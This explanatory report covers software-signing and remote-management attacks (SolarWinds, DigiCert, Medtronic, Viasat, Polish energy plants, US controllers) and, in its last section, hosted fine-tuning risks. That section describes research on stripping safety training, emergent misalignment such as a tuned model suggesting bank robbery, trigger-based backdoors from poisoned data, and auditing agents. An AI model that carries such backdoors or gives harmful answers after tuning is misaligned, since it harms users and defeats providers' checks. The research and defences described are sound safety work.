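The obvious remedy after an attack like this is to revoke the certificate so that computers stop trusting it. SolarWinds did so on 8 March 2021, 12 weeks after it learned of the attack. According to SolarWinds (2021), the company had used the same certificate to sign many products that were not known to contain the backdoor, and revoking it might have stopped those products from working too. The company first had to rebuild and re-sign them, and customers then had to update or reinstall their copies. N-able's *Digital Certificate Update for MSP Products* (2020), a notice about SolarWinds products for companies that manage other businesses' computers, announced a later revocation date to give more time.

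Revocation also does more to stop new installations than to remove old ones. SolarWinds warned that operating systems would refuse to install software signed with the revoked certificate, but said customers with an existing copy might see no immediate effect. Customers therefore still had to find and replace the affected version. If SolarWinds had used separate certificates for different products, it could have revoked one sooner, with less disruption to the other products.

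An attacker can also obtain a valid certificate without compromising a software vendor. In April 2026, an intruder sent support staff at DigiCert, a large certificate authority, a malicious file disguised as a customer screenshot. Help Net Security's *DigiCert breached via malicious screensaver file* (2026) reports that the intruder compromised two support computers and used a function that let staff view customer accounts. That function exposed codes for collecting certificates that DigiCert had approved but not yet delivered.

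The function was a maintenance channel into a company whose certificates other people's computers trust. It probably looked fairly harmless because it could not be used to manage accounts or place orders. DigiCert found the first compromised computer within 24 hours. The second, which lacked working security software, went unnoticed for almost two weeks.

DigiCert revoked 60 certificates and tied 27 of them to the intruder. Outsiders had reported 11 of those 27 after finding links to malware, and DigiCert identified the other 16 itself. The company called itself "lucky" that a researcher had reported the misuse and helped uncover the second computer. *Microsoft Defender Incorrectly Flagged DigiCert Root Certificates as Malware* (Hanspal, 2026), a short statement on DigiCert's website, reported a limited number of misissued certificates and no evidence of wider customer impact. The number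 was small, but someone had already used some of the certificates to sign malware that steals information.

Other attackers apply for certificates themselves. At a meeting of the CA/Browser Forum (2025), the standards group for certificate authorities, participants discussed shell companies set up to sign malware and dormant companies whose identities criminals had taken over. In such cases the signature may work as designed and connect the file to a registered company, but the company exists to distribute malware.

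In early 2026, certificate authorities cut the maximum life of code-signing certificates from 39 months to 459 days, under a rule described in DigiCert's *Moving to 459-day validity for public Code Signing certificates* (2025). This limits how long a stolen key can make new signatures, but the Forum's discussion suggests that it will do little about fraudulent applicants. Most of the abuse involved one-year certificates, which the new limit still allows.

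A customer can make signature checks more useful by accepting only software signed by vendors it has chosen, so that a valid certificate in an unfamiliar company's name fails the check. That would stop most shell companies, but not another attack like the one on SolarWinds. Signing AI models has the same limit, because a signature can show that a model file is unchanged but not that its training was sound.

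### Medtronic: closing a route before a known attack

Clinic staff use a pacemaker programmer to test an implanted heart device and change its settings, roughly as plant engineers use an engineering workstation with a controller. Medtronic's CareLink 2090 and CareLink Encore 29901 programmers could receive new software by USB or over the internet from the company's Software Distribution Network.

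The weakness in the pacemaker programmers was in how they received updates. AUSCERT's *Medtronic 2090 Carelink Programmer Vulnerabilities* (2018), a copy of a US government advisory, explains that the programmers relied on a private encrypted connection to protect updates. They did not verify the origin or integrity of the update files, or confirm that the connection was still working before requesting an update. A signature check in the programmer would have provided a second layer of protection if the connection failed.

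Billy Rios and Jonathan Butts, researchers at the security company WhiteScope, found the problem. At a conference in August 2018, they showed that a pacemaker programmer could accept software from a counterfeit update service and then change a pacemaker's settings, according to the Star Tribune. They said they had first reported the issue in January 2017, 570 days before 9 August 2018, according to Naked Security. Medtronic acknowledged that it had taken too long to analyse the problem.

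Medtronic said in its first bulletin, in February 2018, that it had found no new safety risks and planned no product update. After further review with the researchers and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), it concluded that an attack could harm a patient, depending on the attacker's intent and the patient's condition. DAIC (2018), a cardiology publication, reports that on 5 October the FDA approved a change to block access to the update network. Medtronic blocked access on 11 October, almost 21 months after the researchers' first report.

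About 34,000 programmers were affected. FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall Medtronic CareLink Encore 29901 Programmer* (2018) lists 4,072 of the newer model, and RegDataLab's *Z-0406-2019 Class II Ongoing* (2018), which reproduces the corresponding entry for the older one, lists 30,172. Both records count the machines that program implants, although Davis's *Medical device vendor disables internet updates over hacking risk, FDA alerts* describes the 34,000 as implantable devices. Medtronic told doctors they did not need to reprogram or replace any implants.

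Medtronic's *Urgent Field Safety Notice* (2018) said the company had received "zero (0) reports" of anyone using the weakness to install unauthorised software. Its *Security bulletins* (2018) still recorded no cyberattack, privacy breach or patient harm when Medtronic reopened the network in January 2020. Because there was no known intrusion, the time to detection here is the time researchers took to find the flaw.

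The absence of reports is reassuring but not conclusive. Security researchers told the Star Tribune that it would be very hard to tell whether someone had attacked an implanted device. The pacemaker programmers also did not check where updates came from, so they may not have produced a clear record of a fake update.

Doctors disagreed with the researchers about how much the flaw mattered. Kevin Wheelan, a cardiologist who had worked on Medtronic clinical studies, called the combination of events an attack would need "almost impossible to envision" outside a staged demonstration. The Star Tribune listed obstacles including the need for access to the hospital's network and physical closeness to the patient. The attack was probably difficult, but the need for closeness gave less protection than it might seem to. Davis reported that a compromised programmer could affect an implant during surgery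 or a follow-up visit, when clinic staff would bring the two together anyway.

### What closing an update channel costs

Medtronic could close its network route with tolerable disruption because the programmers did not need an internet connection for normal use with patients. The company could still deliver updates by secured USB, and customers who already updated that way did not have to change anything.

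For the others, each repair now required a person to handle the machine. In its *Urgent Field Safety Notice* (2019), Medtronic said that a representative or other authorised person would install a security update on each programmer. Updating about 34,000 units worldwide this way must have taken more work than a network download, although Medtronic gave no figures for how long it took. Manual delivery also carries a risk, because a USB drive can spread harmful software between machines. CISA's Havex advisory had warned industrial operators to be careful with such drives.

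The network route stayed closed for nearly 16 months. Meanwhile, in March 2019, Medtronic disclosed a separate weakness in the radio link between its programmers and some implanted defibrillators. FDA's *Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities Affecting Medtronic Implantable Cardiac Devices* advised doctors to keep using the devices while the company developed updates. A year later, Medtronic's *Urgent Field Safety Notice* (2020) told customers that it would update the programmers once software was available. The network had reopened by then, so the closure probably did not delay this repair. But if a fix had been ready in the spring of 2019, the company would have had to deliver it by hand.

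The temporary closure seems to have been the right choice. It stopped attackers from using a weakness that researchers had already demonstrated in public, while doctors kept a working device and a slower way to update it. It is harder to explain why the route stayed open for so long after the first report, since Medtronic could have switched it off before a repair was ready.

Closing the fast update route permanently would be harder to defend, because devices would keep their known flaws for longer and staff might put off updates that required a visit. If new flaws appear in a product every week, even a few months without fast updates could be more dangerous than a small chance of a malicious one.

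Some customers wait before installing a new version, hoping that someone else will find any problem first. This works only if detection is quick. A two-week delay might have helped an eWON customer, if the customer then downloaded a fresh copy, but it would have done nothing against SUNBURST, which went undiscovered for months. AI developers face the same choice when they update public packages such as LiteLLM, which attackers later compromised.

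US law has since moved towards keeping medical devices updatable. In December 2022, Congress added section 524B to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. It covers new submissions to the FDA for devices that contain software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to cyberattack. Manufacturers must have a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities after the device goes on sale. They must also release updates on a reasonable, regular schedule for known unacceptable vulnerabilities, and as soon as possible for critical ones that could cause uncontrolled risks.

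The law does not require manufacturers to deliver these updates over a network, so a company might comply by sending out USB drives if it could distribute them quickly enough. But a manufacturer that closed its only practical update route without replacing it would struggle to comply. The requirement took effect on 29 March 2023. It applies to devices that the FDA authorised earlier only when the manufacturer makes a change that requires a new FDA review.

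FDA guidance from September 2023 addresses the weakness in Medtronic's programmers more directly. It recommends that devices install only updates that pass a cryptographic check of their authenticity. It also asks manufacturers to describe the whole path an update takes to the device. Unlike the statute, the guidance is not binding, but a manufacturer that ignores it can expect questions when it seeks approval.

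## Viasat and the Polish energy plants: remote management turned against equipment

A device that verifies every update, as the FDA recommends, can still carry out a harmful command. Companies with equipment spread over a wide area send it commands every day to read measurements, change settings or restart unresponsive machines. These commands use functions already built into the equipment, so a signature check on new software does not apply to them.

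In February 2022, intruders used the management network of the satellite company Viasat to disable tens of thousands of internet modems. In December 2025, intruders damaged control equipment at 30 or more Polish wind and solar farms and stopped a steam turbine at a heating plant.

### Why a harmful command can look normal

Sending a technician to every device would be slow and expensive. A satellite internet company has modems in homes across a continent. CERT Polska, one of Poland's national cyber response teams, writes in its *Energy Sector Incident Report* that the substations connecting wind and solar farms to the grid typically have no staff.

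A device can check that a command came over the management network, that the sender logged in correctly and that the command is one it supports. An intruder with a working account on that network passes all three checks. For example, a technician may order a factory reset as an ordinary repair for one faulty machine. If an intruder sends the same command to every machine on a site, each machine receives exactly what the technician would have sent.

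The operator can detect the intruder from circumstances that a single modem cannot see, such as how many devices receive the command, at what hour, and whether anyone had planned the work. The operator could also require a second person's approval before a command goes to thousands of devices.

### Viasat: tens of thousands of modems in one morning

In April 2021, Viasat bought the European broadband business that used the KA-SAT satellite. At the time of the attack, a subsidiary of the previous part-owner, Eutelsat, was still running the ground network for Viasat. The main public account is Viasat's *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022), published five weeks after the attack.

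The intruder got in through a misconfigured VPN appliance, a device that lets authorised staff into a private network from outside. The intruder then moved through the management network to the part that staff used to operate the service, and sent commands to a large number of home modems at once. These commands, which Viasat called "legitimate, targeted management commands", overwrote key data in the modems' memory, so the modems could no longer connect.

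The attack began at about 03:02 UTC on 24 February 2022, the day Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Modems in Ukraine flooded the network with traffic, making it hard for other modems to stay online. As staff forced these modems off, more took their place. Other modems were meanwhile gradually dropping off the network, and from about 04:15 large numbers across Europe disconnected over about 45 minutes. Viasat noticed the attack within minutes because its effects were so visible, but its account does not include the date when the intruder first got in.

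The attack affected several thousand customers in Ukraine and tens of thousands elsewhere in Europe. It did not reach the government and mobile customers whom Viasat managed directly. US and EU officials said the aim was to disrupt communications for Ukraine's government and military, according to the news site The Record. The US, the UK and the EU blamed Russia for the attack in May 2022.

Aerospace America, a magazine for aerospace engineers, compared Viasat's account with a Johns Hopkins University study and an independent researcher's examination of one damaged modem. In all three, the intruder entered through the VPN appliance. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. A modem in a customer's home would hold no record of how someone entered the operator's network, so the outside researchers probably relied on Viasat for that step.

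Viasat found no tampering with its firmware and no sign that the intruder had used its update channel. However, DEF CON's *Defending KA-SAT* (2023), the summary of a later talk about the response, describes malware on the modems and several separate attacks on the network. Both accounts can be true if the intruder used management commands to install and run the malware.

Viasat largely stabilised the network within hours and fully stabilised it within several days, but customers with disabled modems waited longer. A factory reset could fully restore a modem, and some modems received fixes over the air, but those that could not connect could not download one. Viasat judged that replacing the modem was quickest for many customers, and by 30 March it had shipped nearly 30,000 new modems to distributors. It sold its service wholesale and did not usually deal with households directly, which probably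 made it harder to guide each one through a repair. Attempts to interfere with the service were continuing at the end of March, according to CCDCOE's *Viasat KA-SAT attack (2022)*, an entry in a legal reference work from a NATO-accredited research centre.

### Poland: substations with default passwords

On 29 December 2025, during cold and snowy weather in Poland, intruders attacked at least 30 wind and solar farms, a plant that supplies heat to almost half a million customers, and a manufacturing company. CERT Polska found no motive beyond destruction and compared the attacks to arson.

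At each farm, the attackers targeted the substation that feeds electricity into the distribution grid. A controller there sends readings to the distribution operator, the company that runs the local grid, and relays the operator's instructions. Each substation also had a combined firewall and VPN gateway, which was reachable from the internet and accepted a password without a second form of identification.

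The intruders reset every gateway to its factory settings and erased most of the evidence, so CERT Polska could not establish exactly how they got through. Some gateways had known security flaws that went unfixed for long periods. Companies in the industry also commonly reuse accounts and passwords at several sites, so one stolen password might have given access to many substations.

Many of the farms had divided their networks into segments, which should have limited the damage, but the intruders had administrator rights on the gateway that enforced the division.

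The intruders found equipment that still had its default passwords. Most of the farms used Hitachi controllers. The intruders logged in through a default account that was allowed to change firmware, and uploaded a corrupted version that made the controllers restart endlessly. The file had a version number that none of the farms used, so the intruders had probably prepared it from a copy obtained elsewhere.

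Hitachi had already added a feature that checks a firmware file's digital signature, but owners had to turn it on, and none of the farms with controllers that supported it had done so. The feature might not have protected them anyway, because intruders could bypass it through a flaw that Hitachi fixed in a later version.

The intruders attacked the other equipment without using altered firmware. They deleted system files from controllers made by another company, Mikronika, and, at two sites, from protection relays, which detect electrical faults and isolate them. The relays shut down and would not restart. If the installers had followed the manufacturer's recommendations, the relays would have disabled the default account automatically. The intruders also reset the devices that connect older equipment to the network, then changed their passwords and gave them unreachable network addresses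 to slow repairs.

The computers that displayed the substations' status provide unusually direct evidence that replacing a default password can stop an attack. The intruders got into the computers that had the default password and ran malware that destroyed their files. They also tried to break into computers with a different password, but failed, and those computers survived. CERT Polska does not say how many computers were in each group, but the intruders, the day and the type of site were the same for both.

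### The large heating plant

At the large heating plant, intruders stole credentials that let them distribute software to the plant's computers, and they used this ordinary administrative function to send out a program that destroys files. Antivirus software did not detect the program, but a separate security tool stopped it on more than 100 machines because it had begun to alter decoy files that the tool was monitoring. The intruders tried a modified version the same day, which also failed. They did overwrite parts of the disks on at least one server through a remote console.

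Someone had already explored the plant's network between March and July 2025, with particular interest in its industrial systems, and the security tool had detected a probable attempt to steal passwords. This earlier activity took place mostly during business hours. CERT Polska could not confirm that the same people returned in December. The December intruders moved between machines through the same remote desktop route the staff used, so their connections attracted little suspicion.

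### The second heating plant

CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*, from August 2026, disclosed an attack on a smaller plant that supplies heat to about 50,000 people. At about 7 a.m., its steam turbine and process water treatment system stopped while contractors were doing maintenance. Its staff assumed that the contractors had made a mistake and reported the event only for information. CERT Polska knew about the other attacks that day and treated the event as a possible intrusion from the start.

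The investigation took more than three months and traced the attack to a wind farm. A mobile router linked the farm's substation to the distribution operator over a private mobile network separate from the public internet. After breaking into the farm, the intruders used this router to enter the private network, where they found a controller belonging to the heating plant. The controller still had its default administrator password and was connected to the plant's control network.

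The private network allowed any device to contact any other, although the farm and the heating plant had no apparent need to communicate. The distribution operator required the data link to each substation's controller to use a serial connection, which is harder to exploit as a way into the operator's own systems. But it set no requirement for the router's administrative interface, which left that maintenance channel open.

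The intruders spent a week exploring the plant's network. They tried twice, three days apart, to log in to its main firewall and failed both times, but they were already behind it. On 29 December they switched several Siemens controllers to "stop" and, according to plant staff, set passwords that prevented anyone from restarting or reprogramming them.

At about 7:30, operators began resetting the controllers and reloading their programs from backups. The outage was short, and customers kept their heat and electricity. But the intruders remained in the network until about 10:10 and might have been able to attack the restored controllers again. The resets also erased the controllers' logs, which left investigators with less evidence, though restarting first was probably right in a plant that heats homes in December.

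Investigators disagree about who was responsible. CERT Polska found that the attackers' infrastructure largely overlapped with that of Dragonfly, Symantec's name for the group behind Havex. Infosecurity Magazine's *Russian-Linked Hackers Accessed Polish Power Plant OT Network Through Private APN* instead links the attacks to Sandworm, another Russian state-backed group.

### Comparing the failures

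| | Viasat | Polish wind and solar farms | Smaller Polish heating plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authentication | Misconfigured VPN appliance | Password-only gateway, then default passwords on equipment | Default password on a controller with a mobile link |
| Network separation | Intruder moved from one part of the management network to another | Intruders controlled the gateway that separated the segments | Private mobile network let any device contact any other |
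| Firmware checks | No known firmware tampering | Signature check switched off where available | No known firmware tampering |
| Recovery | Network stable in days, but modem replacement still under way after five weeks | Permanent damage to some devices | Work began within about half an hour, from backups |

Better firmware checks would have helped only at some of the Polish farms. Most of the other damage came from functions available to any administrator, such as deleting a file, changing an address or stopping a controller. Stronger logins would have helped more, but they would not have solved everything. The company that installed the wind farm's mobile router had changed its default password, and CERT Polska could not determine how the intruders got past the new one.

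All three places had network separation on paper. It failed because a single device or setting could undo it, much as an insecurely configured firewall undid the buffer zone at Petro Rabigh.

Recovery depended mainly on whether someone with a working backup could get to the equipment. The heating plant had staff on site and copies of its controllers' programs, whereas Viasat's broken equipment was in tens of thousands of homes. SecurityWeek, a trade publication, reported that some of the Polish control devices were permanently damaged, so no reset or backup could restore them. CERT Polska gave no figure for how long the farms took to recover.

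### Intruders with the vendors' own software

In 2026, attackers targeting US infrastructure went further by using the programming software that engineers use. The FBI and six other agencies described the attacks in *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), an advisory written in April and expanded in July. The attackers ran software from Rockwell Automation, Schneider Electric and Siemens on rented servers and connected it to controllers that owners had left open to the internet, in effect setting up their own engineering workstations. The advisory identified no new flaw in the products.

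The attackers first copied the controllers' programs, then changed or deleted parts of them and altered what operators saw on their screens. At one site, the modified program kept the normal control functions but overrode the instructions that held the process within safe limits. Some changes disabled shutdown and alarm functions, so equipment could become dangerous without warning staff. The attackers did this with commercial software, whereas the 2017 TRITON attack, which sought a similar result, required malware developed for one model of safety controller.

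Commercial software also makes detection harder. According to IntelFusions' *CyberAv3ngers pre-positioned servers to hit water PLCs* (2026), researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks thought the traffic could pass for authorised engineering work. They found that the group had spent 18 months building and rotating its servers. A controller that accepts connections only from a few known workstations would block such a server whatever software it ran, and the FBI recommends this kind of restriction.

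The advisory repeats the key-switch advice that followed TRITON. It also tells owners to check a backup before restoring it, since they may have saved it after the attackers changed the program.

The July update lists private mobile networks among the isolated arrangements that owners should consider for remote equipment, but that advice needs care after the Polish investigation. Less than three weeks after the update, CERT Polska described in its *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) how intruders had crossed such a network, and warned that the same weak configuration was common in Poland and widely used abroad. A private network still keeps out strangers on the internet, but CERT Polska recommends blocking contact between the devices on it and, where a plant cannot verify how the network is set up, trusting it no more than the internet.

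A second wave of attacks hit US water utilities in late July. According to the FBI's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026), utilities in at least seven states reported that attackers had changed controllers' addresses and passwords, as in Poland, and locked out the operators. Some systems lost pressure or flooded. The notice named no attacker, but *What we know so far about the hacking campaign* (Jones, 2026) reported that Iran-linked groups were suspected. According to *Hackers Target Over 100 U.S. Water Systems in a Single Month* (Abdullahi, 2026), CISA counted more than 100 exposed water systems that hackers had targeted in July, but only some of them were disrupted.

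Some utilities may not have known that their equipment was exposed. CISA (2026) warned that the attackers were reaching controllers through mobile modems that staff, vendors or contractors had installed, sometimes without documenting them. Routine scans of a utility's internet connections may miss these modems. The FBI added that contractors often give several customers similar network setups, so an attacker who finds a weakness at one utility may be able to use it at others.

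### What local control preserved

The Viasat attack also cut the satellite link to 5,800 Enercon wind turbines in Germany. Technicians could no longer monitor or control them remotely, but the turbines kept generating electricity because each had its own automatic controls. The Polish farms also kept generating, although the distribution operators had lost contact with them. Poland's transmission operator saw no effect on grid stability, and analysis suggested that the grid would have remained stable that day even if all 30 farms had stopped.

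In these cases operators used the remote link to supervise equipment that could run from moment to moment without it. A modem, by contrast, is useless without a connection. Even a turbine that runs well on its own is harder to maintain without the link, because someone has to visit it to find faults that would normally appear on a screen.

Local control also depends on intact local controllers. CERT Polska warned that the intruders had enough access at the Polish farms to put generation at risk, so the farms may have kept generating partly because of what the intruders chose to damage. At the smaller heating plant, the intruders reached the controllers that ran the process, and the turbine stopped. At the US site with the altered safety limits, automatic operation had itself become dangerous.

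The remaining fallback is to run the equipment by hand. The FBI found that the harm to each water utility depended partly on whether it could switch to manual operation, and on whether the affected controller ran equipment or only monitored it. According to CISA, some utilities worked manually for a sustained period, and some areas received boil-water notices. The FBI advises utilities to practise manual operation regularly, which requires trained staff who can reach sites that may normally run unattended.

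## Fine-tuning services: what customer data can change in a hosted model

The intruders at the Polish wind farms needed an administrator's powers before they could change anything, but a fine-tuning customer can change a model with only an account, because that is the service the provider sells. The customer supplies examples of good answers, perhaps in a company's own style or a specialist vocabulary, and the provider trains a copy of its model to answer in the same way.

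### A job from upload to deployment

*Safety at One Shot* (2026) describes the usual arrangement. The customer uploads a dataset, and the provider trains the model on it and runs the result on its own servers. The customer can send requests to the tuned model but never receives its weights.

A customer posted the log of a failed fine-tuning job on OpenAI's forum (*Fine-tuning job fails after 3 retries during moderation eval refusals_v3*). OpenAI's system validated the files in seven seconds, queued the job and started training three seconds later. About 47 minutes after that, it had saved two checkpoints and created the new model. It then began a safety test, which crashed three times because of an internal error, so the job failed even though the training had succeeded.

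Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes the checks for its hosted versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4. Software screens the training data for violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm, and stops the job if it finds content above a set severity. After training, Microsoft simulates a conversation with the tuned model and blocks deployment if too many answers are harmful. Customers cannot change the thresholds.

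| Step | Shared systems it may use | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Upload | Storage, and the software that reads the file | No model |
| Screening | Screening software | No model, but it can stop the job |
| Training | Processors, and the original weights as a starting point | The customer's copy |
| Testing | Testing software | No model, but it can block the copy |
| Deployment | Machines that run models for customers | What the customer's users see |

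Fine-tuning starts from the original weights but saves its results separately, so other customers keep using the unchanged model. The saved results may be only a small set of extra numbers that the provider applies on top of the original weights, a method called LoRA.

Discussions of fine-tuning often merge three risks. The tuned copy may be less safe than the original. Someone may have poisoned the training data by planting examples in it to give the model a behaviour its developer does not want. An uploaded file may let an attacker break into the provider's machines. These risks affect different people, and evidence for one is only weak evidence for the others.

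### Losing safety training

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues tested whether this training survives fine-tuning. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, through OpenAI's public service, and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat, which has seven billion parameters. They gave each model 330 harmful instructions in 11 categories before and after tuning, and GPT-4 scored the answers from 1 to 5. The table gives the share of answers with the worst score.

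| Tuning data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before and after | Llama-2-7b-Chat, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Ten openly harmful examples | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| Ten examples with no openly harmful content | 0% → 87.3% | 0% → 72.1% |
| Alpaca, a harmless public dataset | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly, another harmless public dataset | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |

The second row gives the highest result across several training lengths. The starting figures differ because each dataset came with its own standing instructions to the model.

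Tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on the ten openly harmful examples cost less than $0.20. The harmless datasets had a much smaller effect, but they matter more to an honest customer, who could weaken a model's refusals without knowing it. The resulting harm depends on how the model is used. A tuned model that only sorts invoices may never receive a harmful request, but a tutoring chatbot for teenagers probably will.

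Qi and colleagues told OpenAI about these results before publication, and OpenAI's *Deprecations*, its list of retired products, set 23 October 2026 as the shutdown date for GPT-3.5 Turbo. But later models have shown the same weakness. Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, successfully reproduced eight published attacks through OpenAI's service, using models that included GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. *Test-Time Training Undermines Safety Guardrails* (2026) reports that two open models, the larger with 120 billion parameters, also lost their safeguards when tuned through Tinker, a hosted service.

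In all these experiments, the damage was limited to the tuned copy, so the provider's other customers were unaffected. The attacker gets a model that complies with more requests than the provider intended.

### Narrow tuning, broad changes

In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that GPT-4o, after fine-tuning on insecure code, gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. They called this emergent misalignment.

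In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tuned copies of GPT-4o on bad advice in a single field, such as health, law or car maintenance, and tested them with 44 prompts on other subjects. Bad advice in every field produced broad misalignment, while good advice in the same fields did not. One copy, tuned on bad car advice, suggested robbing a bank when the user asked how to make money quickly. A version of GPT-4o without safety training reacted in much the same way, so the misalignment is not simply a loss of learned refusals. It also appeared in o3-mini, a reasoning model, when the researchers rewarded wrong answers instead of supplying examples of them.

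When tuning makes a model broadly misaligned, it probably does so by strengthening a character the model learned from its original training text. Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into features people can interpret. They found one feature, which they called a "toxic persona", that was active in every misaligned copy. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and weakening it made the misaligned copies behave better. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports a stronger test. Blocking a small group of such features throughout tuning cut broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero, and adding them to an untuned model raised it to as much as 45.4%. For comparison, the test was also run with a random group of features.

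This explanation makes data screening look harder. Betley and colleagues found that training on the same insecure code did little damage to the model if the dataset presented the code as material for a security course. Screening only the code would reveal almost no difference between the two datasets.

It is less clear how often an honest customer would cause this by accident. Wang and colleagues found broad misalignment from human-written data only when the tuned model had also become slightly incoherent or the original was already slightly misaligned. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for four open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Human-written web pages about villains and domination did not reliably cause the effect, but synthetic questions and answers based on the same pages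 did. The synthetic data differed from the web pages in both authorship and format, so it is hard to tell which mattered. Customers normally upload examples in a question-and-answer format, so I don't find the web-page result very reassuring.

*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that a tuned model can behave much worse on some test questions than on others, so a good average score may hide serious failures. The original model's internal activity on a question partly predicted how the tuned copy would score on it. A provider might be able to use this to choose better test questions.

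The damage can be easy to reverse. In one of Wang and colleagues' experiments, further tuning on 200 harmless examples removed the misalignment completely. This helps a customer who caused the misalignment by mistake, but not a provider whose customer wanted the harmful version.

### Poisoned training data

A customer who deliberately weakens a model knows what is in the dataset. In a poisoning attack, the person training the model is the victim. The consequences also depend on where the poison enters. Planted examples in a customer's file affect that customer's copy, while planted pages on the public web could enter the provider's original model and reach everyone who uses it. (Theft from a training-data supplier, as at Mercor, exposes data but does not in itself alter a model.)

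In October 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported the largest public experiment on poisoning. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. They planted 100, 250 or 500 documents in the training data to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a particular trigger. The trigger made the models produce gibberish, which is fairly harmless and easy to measure.

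The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 documents but not with 100. The largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest, but this did not weaken the effect. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker needed to poison a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. For the 13-billion-parameter model, that would be about 260 million tokens, whereas the 250 documents contained about 420,000.

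Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and GPT-3.5 Turbo a backdoor that made them comply with harmful requests when given a trigger. For the Llama model, increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 made little difference. Without the trigger, the tuned models still refused, so they would probably have passed an ordinary safety test.

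The study does not show that 250 web pages could compromise a commercial chatbot. Frontier models are much larger than 13 billion parameters, and developers give them extensive safety training after the first stage. Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor would survive realistic safety training, though in a separate experiment, further training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor. Teaching a model a more harmful behaviour than producing gibberish might also take more examples.

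For a fine-tuning service, the findings mainly concern the customer's own copy of the model. A poisoned upload would affect the original model only if the provider also trained it on customers' files.

### A breach of the host

An uploaded file passes through the provider's software before it affects any model. If a flaw in that software let an attacker run code, the attacker might reach the provider's weights or another customer's data. This would come under running unauthorised code in RAND's catalogue.

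The tuning experiments are not evidence for or against this risk. *Antibody* (2026), which proposes a defence against harmful tuning, assumes that the provider fully controls the training process and that the attacker influences only the dataset. Other tuning studies make similar assumptions. Training a model to give harmful answers does not give it access to the computer it runs on.

The main safeguard here is tenant isolation, which keeps each customer's files, jobs and tuned models apart from everyone else's. Microsoft runs its safety evaluations in a private workspace for each customer. It keeps only the verdict on whether the customer may deploy the model, and does not store training data as part of the evaluation. Microsoft describes this design but gives no results from attempts to break it. Intruders in Poland crossed a mobile network that was supposed to be isolated, so a provider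 needs to test whether one customer's job can reach another's.

Even perfect isolation would not make a tuned model safer. It would only keep the consequences of a bad job away from other customers.

### How well the defences work

Simple data screening performed poorly in 2023. Qi and colleagues ran 100 openly harmful instructions through three automatic filters, which flagged between 4% and 17% of them. The filters flagged 17% to 27% of the harmful answers. GPT-4 flagged all 100 examples, so a stronger model can fix much of this problem. But neither GPT-4 nor the filters flagged the ten examples without openly harmful content, which had done almost as much damage to GPT-3.5 Turbo as the 100 harmful ones.

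Screening also stops some customers who may have done nothing wrong. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a customer complained that OpenAI had rejected a dataset for its GPT-4.1 models after accepting it for GPT-3.5. The customer had checked the data with OpenAI's own moderation model and found no problems. A single customer's account is not enough to estimate how often screening rejects harmless data.

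Providers can also add safety examples to the customer's data. When Qi and colleagues mixed 100 of them with 100 harmful examples, GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful answers after tuning was 23.0%, compared with 91.8% without the safety examples and 1.8% before tuning.

Testing the tuned copy can reveal damage whatever the data looked like, but only if the test includes prompts that expose it. Qi and colleagues built a copy with a backdoor that gave harmful answers to 4.2% of ordinary test prompts and 63.3% of prompts containing the trigger, so a provider that ran only the ordinary test would have seen a nearly normal model. Results can also change when a provider updates its checks. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a customer reported that a dataset that had once passed OpenAI's test now failed with the same settings, and a reply said OpenAI had released an update to prevent this.

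Egler and colleagues tried to combine these checks. Their auditing agent was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 with tools for reading the training data, questioning the model before and after tuning, and designing tests based on what it found. The agent scored each fine-tuning job's risk from 0 to 10. They ran more than 1,400 audits, with 20 on each of eight malicious and five harmless copies for every set of tools. None of the malicious datasets triggered basic content moderation.

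| What the agent could use | Attacks detected with no false alarms | Attacks detected with 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| A standard test of harmful requests | 0.6% | 19.4% |
| The training data | 18.1% | 23.1% |
| The data, both models and a test tailored to the data | 45.3% | 47.7% |
| All of these, plus a data summary and a programming tool | 6.2% | 56.2% |

The best detection rate, 56.2%, is much better than that of a standard test, and the agent caught each of the eight attacks at least some of the time. But the 1% false-alarm rate comes from only 100 audits of five harmless copies, so it represents a single false alarm. For the agent with every tool, allowing that one false alarm raised detection from 6.2% to 56.2%. A provider would need to test many more harmless jobs before relying on such a sensitive figure.

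Even if the false-positive rate really were 1%, it could cause problems for a large provider. If a provider ran 10,000 jobs and ten were malicious, the agent would catch about six of the ten and flag about 100 jobs from honest customers. Staff could review these 106 or so cases by hand, but automatically rejecting them all would be unfair to most of the customers affected.

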